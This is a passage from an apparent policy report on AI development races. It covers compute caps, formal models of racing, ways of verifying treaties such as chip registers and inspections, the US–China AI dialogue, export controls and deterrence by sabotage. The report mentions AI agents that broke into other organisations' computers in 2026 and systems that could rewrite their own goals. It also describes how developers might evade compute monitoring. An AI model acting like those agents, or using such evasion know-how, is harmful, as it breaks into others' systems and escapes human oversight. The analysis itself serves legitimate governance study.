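| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a capped run after two years | Equivalent computation | Cap that would cancel the gain | Time until a capped run is worth ten times as much |
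|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 36 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 256 times | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues use the lowest of these rates, which comes from historical trends. Aguirre cites a slightly lower one, 2.5 times a year, for image recognition. He is unsure whether it applies to the most capable systems, but thinks a cap would not be useful for long if it did. The rate is hard to measure, and it determines how quickly a regulator would have to lower the cap. A regulator could keep up with a rate of 3 times a year by cutting the cap by two thirds every year, but a rate of 16 times would require an annual cut of about 94%, and a few months of disagreement would then matter.

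An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate, and a regulator might have no warning of the next such jump.

There is also no obvious point at which this erosion would soon stop. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could eventually make computation about 10^12 times as effective. This would take 25 years if effectiveness grew 3 times a year, and about ten if it grew 16 times a year. Forethought also estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is the cap in the MIRI draft. If that rough estimate is right, a training method as efficient as the human brain could produce something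 like human intelligence without exceeding even the strictest of these caps.

### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

Supporters of a cap can reply that it would slow these gains too. Researchers find better methods by experiment, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If developers can't test methods above the cap, they will discover fewer that work at the largest scales.

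This reply is strongest for methods that help only in very large models, but a cap on each run still allows many smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of it were used for training at half its peak speed, OpenAI could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 hours, or roughly 260 such runs in a year. OpenAI uses most of its chips for other work, but a company that could no longer use them for ever larger runs could use more of them for experiments, which might even speed up the search for better methods. To slow that search reliably, governments would have to limit the total computation used for research, which is closer to the common rule in Gan's model, or restrict the research itself.

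Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research, though they concede that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their draft would restrict research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

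Their reason is that a cap would otherwise require increasingly intrusive monitoring. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so does the number of chips someone needs to train a dangerous model in secret. A limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s would have to shrink to one after about two and a half years, and eventually regulators would have to monitor ordinary home computers.

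The ban would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so officials could interview them and monitor where they work. But working out an idea requires far fewer visible resources than a large training run, and companies may already have useful methods they have never published.

### How much of a lead would remain

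Under a cap without a ban on research, companies would compete harder on methods and data. In the earlier example, suppose the leader is six months ahead in both methods and computation, and efficiency improves by 3 times a year. Without a cap, its newest model has an advantage equivalent to 3.7 times as much computation. Once both companies reach the cap, the advantage falls to 1.7 times. If efficiency improves by 16 times a year, the advantage falls from 8.5 times to 4. A cap therefore reduces a lead but does not eliminate it, and it achieves less when methods improve quickly.

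The competition would also be harder for outsiders to see. A very large training run needs a data centre that rivals and governments can find, but a company can keep a better training method secret until it releases a model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so a cap could have this effect if it moved the race from computation to secret methods.

Companies could also make a model more capable by using more computation for each answer. Aguirre's caps cover this, because the computation for an answer counts towards his total and the speed limit applies while the model runs. Scher and colleagues leave the use of existing models largely unrestricted, because the models of 2025 did not seem capable enough to do much AI research themselves. They warn that once models are capable enough, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as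 what people train. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. A cap that began now would therefore probably need more control over use than Scher and colleagues' draft contains.

### Limiting resources in formal models

A cap on the size of training runs is different from a limit on a developer's total computing power, which can reduce safety work as well as speed. In their model of firms racing to AGI, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI, but its effect on the risk of doom if AGI arrives depends on the size of the market. The limit lowers that risk on one side of a critical market size, above which firms race at an expected loss, and raises it on the other.

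Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 80% to 50% but raises the risk of doom on arrival from 20% to 30%. The chance of doom within ten years falls from 16% to 15%. But if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, the total risk rises from 20% to 30%. Unless governments used the extra time to make AGI safer, the limit would do harm in the long run. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that regulating resources can improve welfare, but only in some environments.

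Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a similar reversal when computing power becomes more expensive. Each developer in their model buys some computing power for performance, *X*ₚ, and some for safety, *X*ₛ. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

*X*ₛ^*α* × *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*).

Here *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a higher price leads a developer to halve both purchases, the odds change by a factor of 2^(*θβ* − *α*), which is above 1 only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether a higher price makes a race between identical developers safer. They solved the model for many sets of values and found the pattern robust, but they did not prove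 it as a theorem.

For example, suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and that a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). If *θ* is 1.5, halving both purchases raises the chance to 83%. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance falls to 77%, because the developer loses more from the cut in safety work than it gains from having a less capable system.

Jensen and colleagues do not study a cap, but their equations imply that one could work under a weaker condition than a price rise requires. If two identical developers can buy only a limited amount of computing power for performance, neither can improve its chance of winning by buying more, and both can still buy as much for safety as they like. A cap that binds both then makes disaster less likely whenever *θ* is above zero, that is, whenever more capable systems are harder to make safe. A regulator would still have to tell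 the two uses apart, which is difficult because the same chips serve both and some safety research also improves performance.

They also consider subsidies that make computing power cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as a government wants, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that developers care only about winning, not about how soon they win. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, sometimes even when it goes to the more cautious developer, because the less cautious one may respond by neglecting safety to keep up. A government that could afford only a modest subsidy might therefore do better to offer none. Unlike a very large subsidy, a cap makes developers more equal, and it limits what any of them can build.

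### Benefits that people would give up

People could keep using today's models under the MIRI draft, but they would lose much of what better general-purpose models might do for medicine, science and ordinary work. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead in AI. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. But it estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does work that a training cap would not stop, such as recommending posts and running existing models.

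A long cap could also prolong existing dangers, such as pandemics, if better AI would help protect people from them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about state risk applies in that case. Exemptions for medical research would reduce this risk, but officials would have to decide which models were narrow enough to qualify.

Monitoring chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that, without a cap, superintelligence could put perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and someone could control it, but weaker if it is decades away, because governments would have the monitoring powers from the start.

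### Chips that accumulate before the cap ends

Under a cap on training compute, developers could keep buying chips, both to serve customers and to prepare for the cap's end. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock tripled every year during a three-year cap, developers could make their largest runs 27 times as big when the cap ended. Without a cap, the same increase would have taken about 2.2 years at a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, and developers would have tested intermediate models along the way. If the cap ended suddenly, the first developer to use its stockpile could gain a large lead, so the incentive to race would return all at once.

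Governments could make the jump more gradual by raising the cap in steps. If they doubled it every six months, the same increase would take about 2.4 years. They would have to commit to the schedule early, because companies that had spent years buying chips would press for a faster one.

The MIRI draft also lets its executive council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. A country that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because people would lose the use of today's AI and because they think monitoring would be enough.

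Limits on chip production would reduce the stockpile but not remove the danger, because existing chips are enough for training runs far above any proposed cap.

### A crowd at the limit

A cap holds back the leaders and lets followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that developers can spend up to tens of millions of dollars to rent enough chips for a run of around 10^24 FLOP, usually with little delay. Many companies could afford that. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos give, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion, which far fewer companies could afford.

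In Armstrong and colleagues' model, narrow gaps between developers are dangerous because the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. These gaps matter little while no AI system trained under the cap can cause a catastrophe. But if regulators set the cap too high, or don't lower it as training methods improve, many nearly level developers could reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, and the race could be closer than it would have been without a cap.

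The reward for cheating also grows as the cap gets lower. If everyone else stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a developer that secretly trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would have used a hundred times as much computation as its competitors, compared with 2.1 times for a developer six months ahead in an open race. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have finished that run in less than two days, so inspectors would have to detect it almost immediately.

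## Treaties and other measures between states

A government can impose a cap on companies in its own country, but it has to bargain with other governments for a cap on companies elsewhere. How much the United States and China have to bargain over depends on what each wants from AI.

### Whether the two countries are in one race

President Trump describes AI development as a single race with a single prize, telling reporters in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, partly for defence. In his view, AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and only American companies at the frontier can provide the best protection. That view is hard to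 reconcile with the summer's break-ins, in which American companies' AI systems got into other organisations' computers.

The single-race view would be right about the stakes if the first country to build AGI could use it to dominate the others permanently. In 2024, a US congressional commission took this idea seriously enough to recommend a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But a race requires more than one competitor, and Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

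Chinese advisers' public remarks fit that reading without proving it. At a Hong Kong forum in December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered the American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. An adviser to a government that was betting on self-improving AI would be unlikely to single out those systems for restriction. But Gao does not set policy, and a government with a secret programme would be happy for him to say this.

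Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on earlier work by RAND researchers and others to divide the competition into five contests:

- developing AGI;
- adopting AI throughout the economy;
- supplying the rest of the world with AI technology;
- using AI in the armed forces and intelligence services;
- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in disaster.

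A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another, and a large enough disaster would hurt both countries whoever caused it. Jackson also argues that reaching AGI first would bring benefits over many years, from which each country would have to subtract its losses from accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country gains 100 a year from AGI and loses 40 to accidents, while another starts two years later but loses only 20. The second country's total overtakes the first's after eight years. This argument fails if the first country can use its two-year lead to stop the second from ever catching up, as believers in a single race expect.

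In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that hears its rival vow to win will expect the rival to hurry, and may hurry in response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a vow could move rivals from pacing to racing, but only at intermediate levels of danger. Governments also read signals other than speeches. Chinese officials could infer from American restrictions on chip exports alone that the United States was racing.

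The public evidence about the two countries fits several contests better than a single race. But governments act on what they believe, and the American president says he believes there is a single race.

### When states deploy before they understand the risks

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states competing to be the first to use a technology that could harm both. Unlike the teams in the one-shot race, each state chooses in every period whether to build and use the technology now or wait and learn more. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up or overtake. A state that decides to build also chooses between the most capable version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

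They find that making a technology safer can increase the danger, because states may respond by using a riskier version. In one example, again with invented figures, a state values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at 1 minus its enmity. A cautious version causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise wins half the time. A powerful version causes a disaster 40% of the time and otherwise wins 80% of the time. Researchers then find a technique that halves the powerful version's risk to 20%. The table shows the state's expected payoff from each choice.

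| Enmity | Cautious version | Powerful version, 40% risk | Powerful version, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the new technique makes the powerful version slightly more attractive than the cautious one, so the state switches to it and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. At full enmity, the state was already using the powerful version, so the technique cuts the chance from 40% to 20%. Stafford and colleagues find more generally that safety advances are more likely to reduce the total risk between bitter enemies, and that an advance has to be larger to reduce it between milder rivals. In the example, a technique that brought the powerful version's risk below 5% would make even the milder rivals safer than before.

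The danger also depends on how far behind the weaker state is. A state that is far behind holds back because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, and a state that would not mind losing very much holds back too. But a state that is fairly close behind and strongly wants to avoid losing will gamble on a version it does not understand, and the leader may deploy early to preempt it. If that state caught up, it could wait and learn, and the risk would fall. By contrast, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful.

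Whether it is safer to hold China back therefore depends on how large the gap is and how hostile the two governments are, and nobody has measured either in the model's terms. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although in the United States companies build the systems and mostly decide when to release them. In the model, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

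### What earlier arms races can show

American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Stafford and colleagues suggest that this fear also helps explain why the United States went ahead despite worries that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the fear explains the start of the project better than the test, because in late 1944 Allied investigators found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

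The case shows that a race can continue after the rival has dropped out, because by then an organisation has a budget and a goal. But the case is a poor guide to how much the United States and China know about each other. Wartime secrecy kept each side from learning what the other could do, whereas American companies can download and test many Chinese models, but neither country can see what the other is developing in secret.

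The reconnaissance satellites that disproved the missile gap in 1961 later made it possible to limit missiles by treaty, because each side could count the other's launchers from space. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and promised not to hide them from each other's satellites or interfere with those satellites. Launchers suited this kind of agreement because they were large, expensive and slow to build.

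The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding more. A compute cap could have the same weakness, since companies would compete on training methods instead. The negotiators' task was also easier than it would be for AI, because a missile silo has one purpose and stays where it is. A data centre can train a dangerous model one week and serve customers the next, and anyone who has the model's files can copy them within hours.

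The Biological Weapons Convention, which also dates from 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

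This is the clearest historical warning against an AI treaty that relies on promises. Many other countries seem to have kept theirs, but most of them had little use for biological weapons, whereas AI is worth a great deal of money. Inspectors would find the largest AI training runs easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory, which can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory. Those runs need buildings full of chips and as much electricity as a town, though they will become harder to detect as training becomes more efficient.

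### How states could check an agreement

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. An inspector would therefore begin with chips, which are easier to count. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and they depend on lithography machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Governments could require chipmakers to record each new chip's serial number and buyer, and owners to report any later sale. China would have to do the same for chips from its own factories. This register would still miss smuggled chips and many of the millions that companies bought before it began.

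The next step is to find undeclared data centres. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days needs about 26,000 H100s working at half their peak speed. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the run draws about 36 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and a grid operator will know about the load. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed caps, needs only about 260 chips and 0.36 megawatts over the same period. An ordinary commercial building could supply that much power and would not stand out in satellite images.

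Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample of chips against the register. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors have a 95% chance of discovering this with 300 checks. One percent of a million H100s is 10,000 chips, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of discovering that 0.1% are missing.

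Counting chips does not show what they are used for. When thousands of chips train one model, they exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer customers' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips, or connect the groups with slower cables so that they cannot easily train a model together. A developer could try to evade these measures with training methods that need less communication, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training across scattered sites.

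In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training. Developers would keep a record of every large run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the record accounted for their fingerprints. They would also repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine.

A chip could also help to prove its location. If it responds to a signal from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

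| Method | What governments could do today | What still needs research or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Track new chips from the factories they control | Finding older, smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Satellites and power records | Find large data centres | Finding small or scattered ones |
| Visits to data centres | Count declared chips, much as nuclear inspectors count material | Access without exposing trade or military secrets |
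| Network monitoring | Measure traffic between machines | Recognising training that a developer has disguised |
| Devices on chips | Check some chips' software, and estimate their location if the owner cooperates | Proving what a chip computed when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors |

Devices on chips are the least mature method because the owner holds the chip. A government's engineers could spend months opening chips to look for the secret keys that make their records trustworthy. Each country would also distrust a device built by the other. The two countries could design the device together and take apart a random sample, but that would require years of joint work that has not started.

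Another difficulty is that the largest companies could finish a forbidden training run within days, so inspectors would need to monitor the biggest data centres continuously rather than visit once a year. Like embedded evaluators, they could keep the details confidential and report only whether anyone had broken the limit.

Today's methods are therefore good enough to verify an agreement that covers only very large training runs in large data centres, provided both countries let inspectors in. They are too weak to verify a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP or a limit on research.

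### The dialogue that began in September 2026

The talks between the United States and China have not gone nearly that far. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. The statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese one uses the term AI and schedules it "in November".

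In a November speech on the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next exchange would take place on 27 November. But in December, Free Press Journal called the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear. It noted that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had led the first round, did not appear to have held talks on the subject when their presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials may have postponed the 27 November exchange or held it without publicity.

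Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that this account named no limits on military systems. The American side did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

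The agreement goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newer agreement might prevent a war started by a machine's mistake, but it does not slow AI development, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

The incident channel could matter more than it seems. If one of the American AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 had entered a Chinese government network, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick warning could have prevented retaliation. The channel will work only if the two sides agree on what they must report. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the two sides should first agree on what counts as an AI accident.

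Neither side has shown much interest in limiting the speed of AI development. Just after the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). Yet he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd, as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks are consistent if he would accept shared testing standards and incident reports but not a cap.

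Each country can point to the other's position as a reason not to slow down. The US Treasury says the Chinese will not pause, and Gao sees no good reason for China to slow its own industry. Neither government appears to have tested the other by offering a specific limit with inspections on both sides. Either could also test the other with a smaller offer, to exchange lists of their largest data centres and let a few inspectors check them, with no limit on what happens inside. If the lists were accurate, both sides would have practice and some trust for a harder agreement. If one side refused, the other would learn that without having limited its own AI development.

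### Export controls

The United States can try to lengthen its lead without an agreement by denying China advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips. He thought the companies were probably many years behind.

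In the simplest account of a race, the leader's time for safety work depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which may be another American company. Suppose a company needs eight months to build safeguards and leads its closest American competitor by three months and the best Chinese company by six. If export controls double its lead over the Chinese company to 12 months, it still has only three months before the American competitor catches up. If instead a common rule makes every American company wait, it has six months, and with both measures it has 12, which is enough. Export controls can therefore add time for safety work, but a domestic rule is needed to make companies use it.

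The controls also make China more hostile. Its commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentioned China's control over rare earths and other critical minerals, which gives it a way to retaliate. In the model of Stafford et al., greater enmity can only increase the danger. Holding back a rival can also increase it if the rival is close enough and hostile enough to gamble. If the controls leave China too far behind to have a realistic chance of winning, they reduce the danger. Bessent's "many years" refers to the gap in chips. Amodei and Scher et al. put the gap in AI models at roughly six to twelve months, which looks more like the dangerous case.

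Export controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify if they lead China to make all its own chips. While China buys chips from abroad, other governments can count them and threaten to stop selling. Once it makes all its own, a register of chips will need its full cooperation. But the controls could help bring about an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If he allows this without getting anything in return, the United States will have less to offer in negotiations.

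### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments could also deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage the winner's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state rushed for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage it. They might start by spying, then covertly interfere with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally use missiles. A state that expected this would have no reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers already deter each other in roughly this way, and want them to make the arrangement more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities.

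Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust, but it does need sabotage that works. In an invented example, a successful dash is worth 100 to the state that makes it and a sabotaged one is worth minus 50. The state will hold back only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than two thirds of the time. If copies of the model and spare data centres let it recover from half of all successful attacks, even certain sabotage will not deter it. Recovery is a real problem for deterrence because files are easy to copy and companies have many data centres.

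Nuclear deterrence also rests on retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. In an AI race, the threatened state would have to strike first, based on its own estimate of how close its rival was to dominance. Intelligence agencies would find it hard to tell an attempt at dominance from an ordinary commercial training run, and progress may come in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The threatened state would risk either bombing a harmless data centre in a nuclear-armed country or waiting for certainty until it was too late to stop its rival.

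Rendall and colleagues add that uncertainty about AI's effect on the balance of power could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if their fears were unfounded. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Covert sabotage would make both problems worse. It might also damage the controls that keep an AI system contained, and a state that expected an attack would have reason to hide its work and finish sooner.

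Threatening to attack data centres is more useful as a backstop to an agreement between two countries. If inspectors caught one country breaking an agreed limit, the other could threaten to disable the data centre involved. Both would know in advance what would provoke an attack, which they do not know today.

### Which race each measure reaches

The table shows which race each of the main measures reaches, and why.

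| Measure | Commercial race | Interstate race | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Partly | No | Companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but foreign governments do not answer to the courts |
| Licensing | Partly | No | It protects time for safety work, but developers abroad can carry on without a licence |
| White House Accord | Barely | No | It adds audits and leaves each company free to choose its speed |
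| Joint limit among American companies | Yes, if it is lawful and they keep to it | No | Chinese developers have not joined |
| National compute cap | Yes | No | It binds every company in the country, while rivals abroad may catch up or pull ahead |
| International compute cap with inspections | Yes | Yes | Both governments accept the same limit and enforce it on their own companies |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Slightly | They may reduce mistrust and false alarms but limit nobody's speed |
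| Pledge of human control over military AI | No | Military use only | It concerns how armed forces use AI, and nobody has said how to check it |
| Export controls | No | Yes, for better or worse | They lengthen the American lead but add to hostility |
| Threat of sabotage | Only if a company's project looks like a national dash | Yes, if it is credible | It lowers the reward for a dash but could start a war |
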